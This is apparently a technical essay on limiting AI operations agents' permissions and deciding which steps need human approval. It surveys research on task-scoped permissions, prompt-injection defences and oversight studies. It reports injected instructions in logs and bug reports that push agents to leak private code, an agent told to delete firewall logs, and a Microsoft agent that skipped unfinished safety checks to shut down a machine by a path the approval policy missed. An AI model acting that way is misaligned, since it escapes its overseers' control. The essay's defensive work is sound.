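The agent now has 60 permissions, five times as many as it started with, and 30 of them serve no purpose. A careful reviewer could find those 30 by comparing the account with the current runbooks. Removing them would be worth the effort because it would halve the number of permissions that an intruder or a mistaken agent could use.

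But when the agent next restores checkout, it will need only 12 of its remaining 30 permissions. The review was right to keep the other 18, because the two added runbooks that are still in use need them.

Those 18 can do damage. If one of the surviving runbooks is for repairing payments, it may include permission to roll back a payment release. The credentials the shop first planned for checkout gave no access to payments, but now a checkout alert at night starts an agent that can roll back a payment release. That would be the right repair if a faulty payment release had caused the slowdown, but it could cause a second outage if payments were healthy. The shop decided that the same agent should handle both runbooks without ever deciding that a checkout alert should authorize a payment rollback.

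The surplus grows with every added runbook, even if the reviews are perfect. With *n* added runbooks in use, each needing 9 permissions of its own, a checkout run needs only 12 of the account's 12 + 9*n* permissions. That is 57% with one added runbook, 40% with two and about 12% with ten. Reviewing the account every week instead of every year would remove stale permissions sooner, but with two added runbooks it would still leave 18 surplus permissions in place during a checkout run. To remove those as well, the shop would have to make the agent's permissions depend on which runbook it is carrying out.

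## Granting privileges by task and taking them back

The simplest way to tie permissions to a runbook is to give each runbook its own account. The invented shop still uses three runbooks, so it would have one account with the 12 checkout permissions and two more with 9 each. When a checkout alert arrives, the harness, not the model, selects the checkout account, and the run starts without the 18 permissions it doesn't need. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise advises developers to scope permissions to the current task and not to "a persistent agent identity".

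Separate accounts work when someone can list a task's permissions in advance. That is realistic for a short runbook but much harder for a request such as "find out why refunds are slow". Companies can use four main methods, alone or in combination.

| Method | What it needs | Where it fails | Whom it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed role with periodic review | A list of permissions and a regular reviewer | Permissions stay in force when the agent is idle or doing something else | Companies whose agent has one or two similar runbooks |
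| Just-in-time elevation | A service that issues temporary permissions, and a person or rule to approve them | Approvers are asleep or approve everything | Teams with an engineer on call and a few powerful steps |
| Permissions computed for each task | A trustworthy task description and fine-grained permissions | The software withholds permissions the task needs, or grants too many | Companies that give agents many different tasks |
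| Priced or budgeted permissions | A price for each permission, and control over every route the agent could use | Nobody has tested the full scheme with agents | Researchers, and companies able to build a prototype |

### Fixed roles with periodic review

A fixed role is a set of permissions that an administrator attaches to an account and that stays in force between runs. Cloud platforms already support fixed roles, and an agent with one doesn't need another service to issue permissions during an outage.

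The drawback of a fixed role is that its permissions are always available. If checkout fails for two hours a month, the agent can still change it during the other 728 hours or so, and so can anyone who takes over the agent. A fixed role is reasonable for an agent whose runbooks are closely related, and for permissions that can do little harm, such as reading checkout's alerts.

### Just-in-time elevation

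Just-in-time elevation leaves the agent's account with few permissions and adds more only when the agent needs them. Unix administrators do something similar with `sudo`, a command that lets an ordinary user run a task with higher privileges without keeping them. Pirch and colleagues argue that agents need a comparable arrangement and find that current agents offer only limited privilege management.

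In the invented shop, it could work like this:

1. The harness proves its identity, which by itself gives it no power over checkout.
2. It asks for permission to restart checkout, naming the runbook and the alert.
3. An issuer outside the agent's reach checks the request against the shop's policy and, if the policy requires it, asks an engineer.
4. The issuer grants a lease, a permission that expires by itself after a set time.

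Surapani and colleagues explain why the identity in the first step should not authorize any actions. If the agent's login credential also lets it change checkout, the shop has created another standing privilege.

Vendors designed most just-in-time products for people. According to *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026), these products check an administrator's identity or approval ticket and then open a time-limited session. An agent can do far more in a 20-minute session than a person can, so the paper proposes tying each credential to a signed description of one action and cancelling it after a single use, much like Microsoft's handles.

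Just-in-time elevation also depends on who approves the requests. Parkinson and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic that users approved 93% of its coding agent's permission prompts. An automatic rule can respond at night, but if it approves every request from the checkout runbook, the only gain over a fixed role is that the permissions end with the run. Just-in-time elevation is most useful for powerful steps that the agent rarely needs, such as rolling back a payment release.

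### Predicting permissions from the task

Software can also try to infer the permissions a task needs from a written description of it. Noyan (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents*, tested this on 600 tasks in a fictional company with six departments. Each task's label lists the minimum permissions it needs, out of a possible 15. Noyan sorts the permissions into three risk tiers, with four in the highest tier (weighted 3), eight in the middle (weighted 2) and three in the lowest (weighted 1). An agent with all 15 therefore has an exposure of 4 × 3 + 8 × 2 + 3 × 1 = 31.

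The system grants a permission only if three layers allow it:

1. The role ceiling lists the permissions that each department may use.
2. The classifier, a small language model with 355 million parameters, reads the task description and estimates how likely the task is to need each permission. The system demands more confidence for riskier permissions.
3. Rules against forbidden combinations remove a permission if it would be dangerous alongside another. One rule stops an agent that can read the database from also making web requests, except in the data analytics department.

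Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the tasks and tested the system on the other 100.

| Layers in use | Average exposure left | Exposure removed | Tasks missing a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 15 permissions) | 31.00 | 0% | 0% |
| Role ceiling | 22.35 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 4.89 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role ceiling and classifier | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |
| All three layers | 4.85 | 84.4% | 23% |

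Few companies would grant all 15 permissions to every task, so the role ceiling is a fairer baseline. The classifier still removes 78.3% of the exposure that the ceiling leaves. Of the 4.85 points of exposure that remain, only about 0.53 come from permissions the task didn't need.

However, the exposure figure also counts permissions the system wrongly removed, so a system that granted nothing would score 100%. When Noyan added the role ceiling to the classifier, the figure rose from 84.2% to 84.4% only because the ceiling removed a needed permission from each of two tasks.

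The classifier alone withheld a needed permission from 21% of the test tasks. Before the experiment, Noyan had required this rate to be under 10% and precision, the share of granted permissions that a task needed, to be at least 0.90. No setting met both requirements. The strictest setting raised precision to 0.94 but withheld a needed permission from 27% of tasks.

Noyan also gave the job to Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger commercial model, with six examples to follow. At comparable settings, Haiku granted too few privileges in only 11% of tasks, but it granted unnecessary ones in 42%, compared with 23% for the small classifier.

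If the hypothetical shop had a 21% failure rate, about one run in five would lack a permission it needed. The agent would have to wait for a person during an outage, or it might look for a way around the refusal. Since the shop uses the same runbooks repeatedly, someone could instead list the permissions each one needs and correct the list after a rehearsal. A classifier makes more sense for requests nobody has seen before.

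Noyan traces much of the remaining error to permissions that are too broad. A single permission to read the database accounts for 25% of the unnecessary grants, because it covers both harmless and sensitive data. Splitting it would probably help more than improving the classifier. In a trial calculation, using a fixed list of rules for the decision about external email reduced the share of tasks left without permissions they needed from 21% to 18%.

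The rules against forbidden combinations of permissions made no difference when used after the classifier, because its grants never triggered them. Without the classifier, the rules reduced the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, but they also blocked 6% to 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Of the 57 blocked tasks, 56 would never have used both permissions in the forbidden pair. Checking combinations while the agent works should avoid blocking such tasks, but Noyan hasn't tested this.

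The classifier reads ordinary text, and Noyan acknowledges that it will grant excessive permissions if an attacker has tampered with the task description. All 600 tasks were legitimate, so the results don't show how often such an attack would succeed. The classifier finishes before the run begins, so a malicious log line the agent finds later can't expand its permissions. In the invented shop, the danger would come from an alert or support ticket that carried an outsider's text into the task description.

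### Why the right permissions are hard to identify

Making a model stricter does not solve the problem. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) summarizes a benchmark, AuthBench, in which leading models withheld access that a task needed while granting access it didn't need. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) concludes that a company can't treat authority as a single level to raise or lower.

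Missing information explains some of these errors. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* (2026) examined the automatic checkers that approve a coding agent's actions in place of the user. Given ordinary requests, the checkers in Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code wrongly approved 54% to 93% of out-of-scope actions, and stronger models did not consistently do better. Of the 143 out-of-scope actions, 132 broke rules that appeared neither in the user's request nor in any tool output, so the checkers had no stated rule to apply.

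When the researchers wrote the rules out and reran the tasks, none of the three agents proposed an out-of-scope action. The shop could add a line to its runbook, such as "Restart checkout only, and do not change its settings or any other service." The shop should still enforce the limit outside the model, because a written rule did not stop every model in Lim and Neo's experiment.

Some tasks have no single smallest set of permissions. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, generated tasks from the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. For Microsoft Graph, which gives programs access to Microsoft's business services, between 29.8% and 33.3% of the tasks had at least two minimal sets of permissions, neither of which contained the other. The rate for Google was 3.2%. Since these are generated tasks, the rates don't show how often working agents run into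 the problem.

For example, an agent can read the details of a project in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, with either of two permissions. One allows 286 operations in 10 services, including changes to data. The other allows 565 operations in 27 services, but only for reading. A company worried about deletion would prefer the second, while one worried about leaks might prefer the first. Xu suggests showing such alternatives to the person who approves the grant. Letting a model choose is a weaker safeguard than that. When six leading models had to choose among grants of different sizes, 22.1% of the time another option on the list was at least as good as their pick on all four risk measures.

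### Policies that change during a run

An agent often discovers which permissions it needs only after it starts work. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that adjusts permissions during the run. Each policy is a list of rules about tools and their inputs. For example, a rule might allow the restart tool only when the target is the checkout service. Ordinary software checks every tool call against the rules and blocks any call that no rule allows.

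In Progent, a language model uses the user's request to write a policy that sets which tool calls the agent may make. The model can propose changes to the policy when the agent learns something new. A solver, a program that tests logical conditions, then searches for a tool call that the new policy allows and the old one did not. If it finds none, the change counts as a narrowing, and Progent applies it automatically. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval.

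Suppose the invented shop's first policy lets the agent read checkout's logs and restart checkout in two data centres. The logs show a fault in only one data centre, so the model removes the other from the policy, and Progent accepts this at once. If the logs then point to a failing cache, adding permission to restart the cache would be an expansion. An instruction planted in the logs could also cause the model to propose an expansion, but the solver would still detect the expansion.

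On AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark, Progent reduced the attack success rate from 39.9% to 1.0% with little effect on ordinary tasks. This test used an approver that accepted every proposed expansion of the policy, which is about the worst a careless reviewer could do. The rate was 2.5% with the initial policy unchanged and 0% with careful human review. Only 6% of the proposed changes were expansions, so a reviewer would have few to consider.

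These results are strong, but the benchmark covers banking, messaging, travel and office work, not infrastructure. Shi and colleagues also assume that the user's original request is harmless. In the shop, an alert replaces that request, so the shop would have to keep outsiders' text out of the part of the alert that Progent uses to write its first policy.

Progent also can't stop a harmful action that the task permits. *Trust Is Not a Score* points out that the evidence for an allowed call may have gone stale. The agent might restart checkout based on an old log after the service has recovered.

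Sub-agents need separate limits too. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) observes that one policy for a whole task cannot give two agents different authority. A sub-agent that only searches checkout's logs doesn't need the restart permission, and Progent can give that sub-agent its own policy.

*Beyond OAuth* (2026) describes a related approach in which services check each call against the user's task and open a permission dialog when a call does not match. If the task leaves a detail for the agent to look up later, the service is expected to open the dialog, so it is better for the agent to settle that detail before submitting the task. At night, there may be nobody to answer the dialog, but a runbook that gives its services and addresses in full should trigger it less often.

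### Permissions with a price and a budget

In 2004 JASON, a group of scientists that advises the US government, proposed charging intelligence staff tokens to read documents, and charging more for riskier access. Later researchers worried that constantly budgeting tokens would burden people. An agent can compare prices at every step without tiring, but the threat of an audit doesn't deter it as it might an employee, so something outside the agent has to enforce the budget.

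Parkinson and colleagues adapt the idea in a proposal called elastic least privilege. It has five parts:

- The baseline is the small set of permissions the agent always holds.
- The envelope is the most it can obtain without its owner changing the policy.
- The ceiling is a set of operations and combinations that the company's security team forbids at any price.
- A lease gives the agent an extra permission for a limited time.
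- The budget pays for leases and refills gradually. When it reaches zero, the issuer withdraws every extra permission.

The cost per minute is

ρ = s(Π) × Σ h_g w(x_g), where s(Π) = 1/(1 − φ).

The sum covers every extra permission *g* that the agent holds. The weight *w* is 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for administration. The factor *h* is 1 for a first request and higher if the agent has made other requests recently, including refused ones. The multiplier *s* depends on Π, the set of dangerous properties in the session, and φ, the share of a forbidden combination already present.

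The combination in the paper's example has three properties: untrusted input, sensitive data, and a way to change something or send data out. A session with one of them has φ = 1/3 and a multiplier of 1/(1 − 1/3) = 1.5, and a session with two has φ = 2/3 and a multiplier of 3. The issuer refuses any request that would add the third, no matter how much budget remains. A property stays with the session even after the agent returns the permission that introduced it, because the model may still have the data in its context.

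In the worked example, a coding agent can read public bug reports by default. These are untrusted input, so its multiplier starts at 1.5. A user asks the agent to fix a failing build in a public repository.

1. At minute 40, the agent leases permission to read the code. This costs 1 × 1.5 = 1.5 units a minute.
2. At minute 46, it has found the fault and leases permission to write. Writing to a public repository adds a second property, so the multiplier rises to 3. The two permissions would cost (1 + 3) × 3 = 12 units a minute, but the earlier request raises this to about 14.
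3. At minute 52, it has finished the repair and returns both permissions.

The total is 6 × 1.5 + 6 × 14 = 93 units. If the agent had leased both permissions at the start for 20 minutes, the total would have been 240 units, and the agent would have held write access for more than three times as long.

Later the agent reads a bug report in which an attacker has planted an instruction to collect and publish the user's private code. The agent starts leasing access to one private repository a minute. Its multiplier is now 3, and the repeated requests raise the total cost from 3.5 to 49.3 units a minute. When the agent asks to publish the code through a proposed change to a public repository, the ceiling blocks the request.

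The agent gets access to eight private repositories before its remaining budget is too small for another. The issuer combines its other requests into one message to the owner, who sees that an agent summarizing bug reports is asking for 22 private repositories. Ten minutes later the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. It tries again to publish, but the ceiling still blocks it because the session has already handled sensitive data.

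Parkinson and colleagues propose this design but don't test it in an experiment. Their example comes from a short simulation, with numbers chosen to make the behaviour easy to see. They do show that the budget limits how much extra authority an agent can hold over time, if every route passes through the issuer and the labels are correct. With their figures (a capacity of 600 units and a refill of 5 a minute), an agent can use at most 900 units in an hour. At a multiplier of 3, that is enough for five private repositories for the whole hour, or fewer if repeated requests increase the units required.

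Limiting exposure doesn't limit harm to the same degree. An agent can copy a repository in seconds, so Parkinson and colleagues advise putting irreversible actions under the ceiling or requiring approval for each use. A planted instruction could also make the agent use up the whole budget and leave it unable to do legitimate work, a particular problem during an outage.

A strict ceiling would block step 3 of the invented checkout runbook. Checkout's logs contain customers' delivery notes, which are untrusted input, its configuration contains a password, which is sensitive, and restarting it changes the system. The shop would need either an exception for that step or a trusted hand-off between two sessions. The first session could read the logs and choose "restart", "add capacity" or "call an engineer" from a fixed list, and the second could carry out the choice without seeing the logs.

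In their October repeat of Yang and colleagues' test, Parkinson and colleagues also checked whether agents respond to visible tool costs without a budget or any enforcement. They added each tool's privilege class and a cost from 1 to 10 to its description. With Qwen3.5-397B, this halved the rate at which the agent used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones, to 19.1%. But the change was mostly that the agent tried the ordinary tools first, since the share of scenarios in which it used a powerful tool at any point fell by only about four percentage points, to 73.0%.

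Prices worked better when combined with an instruction to prefer low privileges and retry after a failure. With both, Qwen3.5-397B completed 51.1% of scenarios without a powerful tool, up from 18.8%. Five of the eight models, though, did this in fewer than a third of scenarios even with the best set-up. Labels take little effort to add to an operations agent's tools, so they are worth using, but the company still has to block the tools it doesn't want the agent to use.

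### Agents that several people share

When a team shares an agent, its permissions should also depend on who is asking. Microsoft's rule is that the environment may narrow a caller's authority, but the agent must never widen it. If a trainee asks the invented shop's agent to roll back payments, the agent should refuse, even though an administrator could make the same request. If an administrator starts the checkout runbook, the agent should get only the 12 permissions for that runbook, however many the administrator has.

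Microsoft's agent distinguishes four roles. Readers can watch the agent but not direct it. Users can chat with it but not change its shared memory and settings. Operators can manage those, but only administrators can approve or delegate high-privilege actions. The platform uses the caller's role to set up the agent's tools, memory and network access before the model starts reasoning, so a persuasive message to the model cannot change the role.

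Under this rule, a developer without access to the cluster can't restart a service through a tool that has access, which is a common use of automation. A company that wants to allow this can give the developer permission to restart only that service. The permission is then listed under the developer's own account, where a reviewer can find it.

When an alert starts the run, the shop could treat the alert as a caller with only the 12 checkout permissions. If an engineer joins the incident and authorizes a payment rollback, that permission should cover only the rollback, and the rest of the run should continue with the original 12.

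### Taking permissions back

Every grant should expire by default. The shop can record the runbook, reason, owner and end date for each grant, and have the issuer withdraw it on that date unless the owner renews it. Permissions for a run should end with the run. Emergency permissions might last a week, long enough for the team to decide whether a runbook needs them. With this default, the 12 emergency permissions that the shop's agent still holds after two years would have expired without anyone having to remember to remove them.

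Some events call for earlier withdrawal. Surapani and colleagues include among these a cancelled task, a leaked credential, unusual calls and a change of model or prompt. Withdrawal can take a little time because services may store a token's approval and will usually finish a request they have already started. The shop should measure this delay before an incident.

Permissions that don't expire need to be checked regularly for use. Under elastic least privilege, a review of the logs leads to proposals to remove baseline permissions that the agent hasn't used and to add to the baseline those it leases in most of its recent tasks. The owner decides on each proposal, because frequent use doesn't prove that a permission is safe to hold permanently, and a permission to add machines may go unused for a year and still be essential on the busiest shopping day.

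A trial run gives better evidence of which permissions a task needs. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests the permissions requested by the rule files that coding agents follow. Its system removes one permission, runs the task again and checks whether the result still passes its functional tests. If it does, the task didn't need that permission.

The shop could do the same in its test environment, with one full rehearsal of the checkout runbook and 12 more that each leave out one permission. The rehearsals must include the step that adds capacity, which the agent normally skips if a restart is enough. The shop should remove permissions one at a time and repeat the test after each removal, because if either of two permissions would do the job, each will look unnecessary while the agent still has the other.

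When the shop retires a runbook, it should retire the matching account as well. With separate accounts, this would have removed the 18 permissions left over from the two retired runbooks. Surapani and colleagues recommend four states for an agent's identity: registered, active, suspended and retired. Suspending the account first lets the shop find out whether anything else depends on it. Retiring it then removes its access permanently but keeps its records, so investigators can still tell which agent took a past action.

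Besides removing the account's permissions, the organization should cancel the agent's keys and refresh tokens, delete its connectors from the credential broker, and switch off the alerts that start it. If other agents share its memory, someone should check the notes it left there. Finally, someone should try the old credentials against each service to confirm that they no longer work.

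## Deciding which steps may run without human review

An agent that holds only the 12 permissions for restoring checkout can still restart it at the wrong moment. Requiring a person to approve each action first is a safeguard, but it saves little work for an engineer who has to get out of bed to approve every command. Microsoft writes that such a person is "still operating the system one click at a time". People who see many prompts also tend to approve nearly all of them.

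### Approval fatigue

The usual evidence for this is that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts, a figure that Parkinson and colleagues and many others repeat. It comes from Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an article about a classifier that approves or blocks commands in the user's place. The article gives no sample size, period or method for the figure. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) put the approval rate at 97%.

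Neither number shows how many of the approvals were mistakes. If 97% of the commands were harmless, an attentive user would approve 97% of them. The figures also leave out commands that never produced a prompt, and about half of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run automatically. The users were also writing code, and a code change is usually easier to undo than a change to a live service.

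Anthropic's August article includes a better test. A research vendor had 1,053 paid testers work in a practice environment, and in each session it replaced one prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89.0%). Testers refused only six of the commands it missed, so requiring approval from both would have raised the share blocked to 89.6%.

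Anthropic was arguing for its own classifier, and its testers had none of their own data at risk. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) found people more alert than Anthropic's testers. One group of 34 people without software backgrounds approved or denied 18 actions by a simulated assistant, and blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task. The prompts were in plain language and seven of the 18 should have been refused, whereas Anthropic's testers had to find a single dangerous prompt, sometimes after dozens of harmless ones.

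*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) uses a model of human attention to argue that a guard that prompts a reviewer 300 times can protect less well than one that prompts five times. The paper did not test this on people, but it fits the decline that Anthropic measured.

Another group in Yan's study could set standing rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for four kinds of action. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 unrequested actions that these rules referred to them. A company can make the same mistake by marking every doubtful runbook step "needs approval", which leaves the decision to whoever is on call.

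People pay more attention to some permission requests than to others. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 107 software practitioners about permission prompts. A fifth approved by default and a third had become less careful over time, but 76.6% said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites a similar finding from Anthropic, that experienced users approve more actions automatically but interrupt the agent more often. These findings support asking people about a few important actions and letting software handle the rest.

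### Google's autonomy levels

Papapanagiotou and colleagues describe how Google decides when an agent no longer needs approval. Their scale has five levels, with a condition for moving from each one to the next.

| Level | What the agent does | What people do | Condition for the next level |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | Investigate, decide and act | Tools for automatic investigation exist and staff use them |
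| L1 | Investigates and suggests a cause | Approve and carry out the repair | The agent reliably proposes the right repair and has a safe way to make it |
| L2 | Also carries out the repair | Approve it first | High precision and strong safety controls in well-defined cases |
| L3 | Repairs well-defined faults without approval | Handle new or complicated incidents | The agent can manage repairs that take several dependent steps |
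| L4 | Manages the whole incident and changes its plan as needed | Set the limits it works within | None |

The step from L2 to L3 is the hardest because it removes human approval. Google tests its agents every night on recent incidents and compares their answers with repairs that engineers have verified. An answer counts as correct only if it gives the exact details, such as which program and version to roll back. The paper requires a "statistically significant" success rate but doesn't specify the threshold. An agent that passes gets L3 only for specific kinds of incident. AI Operator, Google's incident agent, repairs minor incidents at L3 but needs approval for critical operations.

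An L3 agent still works under several restrictions, including Google's ban on standing credentials for developers. Rate limits and automatic cut-offs stop it from repeating an action endlessly. Every system it uses must support a dry run, which predicts a change's effects without making the change.

The agent also can't run scripts directly on production. It sends each request to a separate control plane called Actus, which handles it in four stages:

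1. Actus turns the request into a concrete plan.
2. It does a dry run, confirms that the plan addresses an open incident and looks for other changes in progress.
3. It assesses the risk at that moment. If the risk is high or production looks abnormal, it lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer.
4. After the change, it monitors whether the repair worked.

Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause all agent actions, block new ones or withdraw L3 everywhere.

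The third stage is necessary because the risk of an action can depend on when it runs. Taking a group of servers out of service may be low-risk on a quiet night but not at peak traffic. Google applies its capacity checks and rate limits to people as well as agents, so they also catch engineers' mistakes.

Google hasn't published an error rate for L3 repairs. The benefits it has measured come from help with investigation, which didn't require an agent to change production without approval. Suggesting a likely cause shortened the time to mitigate an incident by 10%, and dashboards built for each incident shortened it by about 44%.

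### Microsoft's rule and the virtual machine

Microsoft has a simpler rule for its Azure agent. Reads run without approval, changes need a person's approval, and the platform blocks deletions. This rule is easy to explain, but it treats restarting a disposable test machine the same as changing a critical production service. An engineer who approves many trivial changes may be less alert to an important one.

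The rule also failed to stop the agent that shut down a virtual machine. The agent had to complete five safety checks before deallocating a machine (shutting it down and releasing the hardware). It had finished three when the logging service failed. It then recalled a similar case in which deallocation had been safe, and went ahead. Its credential was valid and it leaked nothing, but it had not shown that the action was safe.

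The agent should have stopped when it couldn't finish the checks. AWS's scripted runbooks stop by default when a step fails. Microsoft's approval policy should then have required approval for the shutdown, but the agent used a path that the policy did not cover. A control plane like Google's prevents this kind of bypass only if the agent has no other way to change production.

Microsoft plans to replace its rule with a guard that runs outside the agent's reasoning and scores each action on three things:

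- **Operation.** Restarting a machine is less drastic than deallocating it.
- **Target.** A test machine matters less than one that production depends on.
- **Evidence.** Proof that a machine has stopped responding is better than a check that is missing or that the model made up.

In Microsoft's design, low-risk actions with current evidence would run without review, while actions on critical targets or with weak evidence would wait for a person. Microsoft describes this as the least settled part of the design and has published no test results for it.

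### How well software can classify an action

Research on coding agents suggests that such a guard may not be able to determine what a command does from its text. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a standard clean-up command that deletes temporary files in one project and the source code in another, depending on a file it reads. The paper's system, Caper, runs each command in an isolated copy of the workspace, shows the observed effects to a second model, and undoes the command if that model objects.

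In tests where a harmless-looking command hid the damage, 7.8% of Caper's runs ended in harm, compared with at least 35.3% for six existing systems. Caper blocked only 1% of the matching safe commands. But it can't undo anything outside the workspace, so it would not work for restarting a live service. The nearest equivalent is a dry run, in which Kubernetes checks a restart request without applying it, but this doesn't show whether the new copies of checkout will work.

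Information about the target helps a permission-checking model only if the model also has a rule to apply. *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents* tested nine models on the same recorded actions, including service restarts and job cancellations. The models missed 58% of the out-of-scope actions, and 59% when they were also given earlier tool output and each target's owner and status. A written rule about what the agent could change cut the rate to 9%, and the rule and the extra information together cut it to 1%. The rules came from the benchmark's answers, so a company's own rules would probably work less well.

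This may also explain why Claude Code's classifier caught 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's test but missed more than half of the out-of-scope actions in the other study. The commands in Anthropic's test were plainly dangerous, while most of the out-of-scope actions looked ordinary and broke unwritten rules.

Classifiers can also misjudge whether a user has consented. Anthropic's classifier missed 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone too far. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly classified the action as approved, for instance because the user had approved something similar earlier. Microsoft's agent likewise relied on a similar case when it shut down the virtual machine. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.

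### The six agencies' advice

Government advice is more cautious. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026) advises organizations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad or unrestricted access. The guidance, which CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, is joint work by six cyber agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States.

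The agencies recommend the minimum permissions for each task, temporary credentials for powerful actions, and a fresh authorization check for every request. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges. In one scenario, a company gives an agent that installs security updates permission to write almost anywhere. A malicious employee asks it to install an update and "clean up the firewall logs," and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

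On human approval, the main recommendations are:

- The system's designers or operators decide which actions need approval, and the agent has no say in this.
- A person approves any action that has a high impact or would be costly to get wrong, such as resetting a system, sending data out of the network or deleting critical records.
- Requests to delete logs wait until a person has reviewed them.
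- When the situation is uncertain, the agent stops and asks for help.

A strict reading of this would leave little of the checkout runbook to an agent, because checkout handles payments and a restart could count as a system reset. But the agencies also recommend increasing autonomy gradually as an agent proves reliable, much as Google does. In July, the Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated that organizations should start with lower-risk uses before giving agents more autonomy and privileges.

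### Weighing delay against damage

The engineers argue for wider autonomy mainly because of the amount of work involved. Microsoft reports that its own services use more than 1,300 Azure SRE agents, which have mitigated over 35,000 incidents and save more than 20,000 engineering hours a month. Microsoft sells the product and doesn't explain how it counted the hours. If these agents followed the rule Microsoft described in August, people approved every change, and the savings came from the rest of the work. In that case, the figures would be good evidence for using agents but weak evidence for removing approval.

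The agencies conclude that organizations should prioritize resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency. This makes sense for routine work that can wait until morning, but during an outage, waiting for approval prolongs the downtime, so requiring approval can reduce resilience.

A rough calculation shows when approval is worth the wait. Let *p* be the chance that the proposed action is wrong, *c* the share of wrong actions the approver would catch, *H* the cost of a wrong action, and *D* the cost of waiting. Approval is worthwhile if

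*p* × *c* × *H* > *D*.

Suppose the invented shop loses $4,000 in sales while it waits for an engineer to approve a restart, and an unnecessary restart costs $5,000. Even if the engineer catches every mistake, waiting is worthwhile only if more than 80% of the proposed restarts are wrong. For an action that could do $1 million of damage, waiting for the same engineer is worthwhile if more than 0.4% of proposals are wrong. If the engineer catches only 13.6% of mistakes, as Anthropic's testers did, that threshold rises to about 3%.

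So the engineers have a good case for letting agents make small, reversible repairs without review, while the agencies have a good case for requiring review of deletions and other actions that could do lasting damage. The agencies' caution is also sensible when nobody can estimate *H*. *Loop Engineering* (2026) describes a similar division in a coding agent system in production use, where the agents can't migrate databases, write to production data, redirect traffic or do destructive clean-up on their own authority.

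### Sorting the checkout steps

The invented shop could divide its five steps as follows. A conditional step runs without approval only if software the agent can't control confirms that certain conditions hold.

| Step | Class | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Read the alert | Unattended | Reading changes nothing, and the agent can't start without it |
| 2. Read logs and configuration | Unattended | Reading changes nothing, and a filter removes known secrets |
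| 3. Restart the deployment | Conditional | A restart is quick and usually safe, but it may interrupt payments |
| 4. Add capacity if latency persists | Approval required | Extra copies may overload the payment service, which the agent can't inspect |
| 5. Post a summary | Conditional | Staff need the news, but a leaked secret can't be taken back |

Step 2 can run without review only because of the filter. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 98.1% of respondents were more willing to approve read-only access than other requests, yet 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data. If the filter stops working, the agent shouldn't read the configuration until a person approves it. At step 5, the shop could fall back on a fixed message that says only that checkout is slow.

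For step 3, the control plane could require all of these:

- The alert is still open, and the monitoring data is less than two minutes old.
- Recent logs show that checkout itself is failing.
- Nobody is releasing or repairing checkout at the same time.
- The agent has not restarted checkout in the past hour.
- A dry run shows that only the restart timestamp will change.

If the log store stops responding just before the restart, the control plane can't confirm the second condition, even though the command, credential and target haven't changed. It should treat the missing result as a failed check and move the restart to "approval required". Under this rule, Microsoft's agent would have had to stop after its third check. The agent should not be able to use a memory of an earlier incident in place of the missing result.

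New evidence can also justify loosening the restrictions on a step. If the payments team gave the agent a read-only view of its service's health, adding one or two copies of checkout could become conditional. The shop could raise the two-copy limit after the agent had made the right choice in enough incidents.

When a step needs approval, the engineer should see what it will do and what evidence is missing. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems and found uninformative prompts in 31, often because the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the user's files. The shop's request might read, "Restart all six copies of checkout, one at a time. The log store is down, so the cause is unconfirmed." The approval should cover only that plan. *Loop Engineering* ties each approval to one exact version of a plan or code change, so a later version needs a new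 approval.

Silence should never count as approval. If the first engineer doesn't answer within five minutes, the system should call another and pass on the agent's findings. The shop could also test its approvers, as Anthropic's vendor did, by occasionally sending them a request that they should refuse and that has no effect if approved.

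## Recording what the agent did

Whether an agent restarts checkout on its own or waits for an engineer, someone may later have to find out what it did and whether it followed the rules. Cloud platforms log the requests they receive, but these logs cover only part of an agent's run.

### What ordinary cloud logs leave out

Suppose the invented shop's agent requests a restart of the payment service at 02:13, and the proxy rejects the request because the checkout runbook doesn't cover payments. A minute later the agent requests a restart of checkout. The log store is down, so the control plane can't confirm that checkout is failing and calls an engineer, who approves the restart. Kubernetes then logs that the account "checkout-restore-agent" changed the checkout deployment at 02:16:45.

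The entry is correct, but Kubernetes received only the last request. Its log omits the attempt on the payment service, the alert that started the run, the engineer's approval and the text the agent had read. The entry would look the same if someone had planted an instruction in the alert, or if two earlier tries had failed before they reached the cluster.

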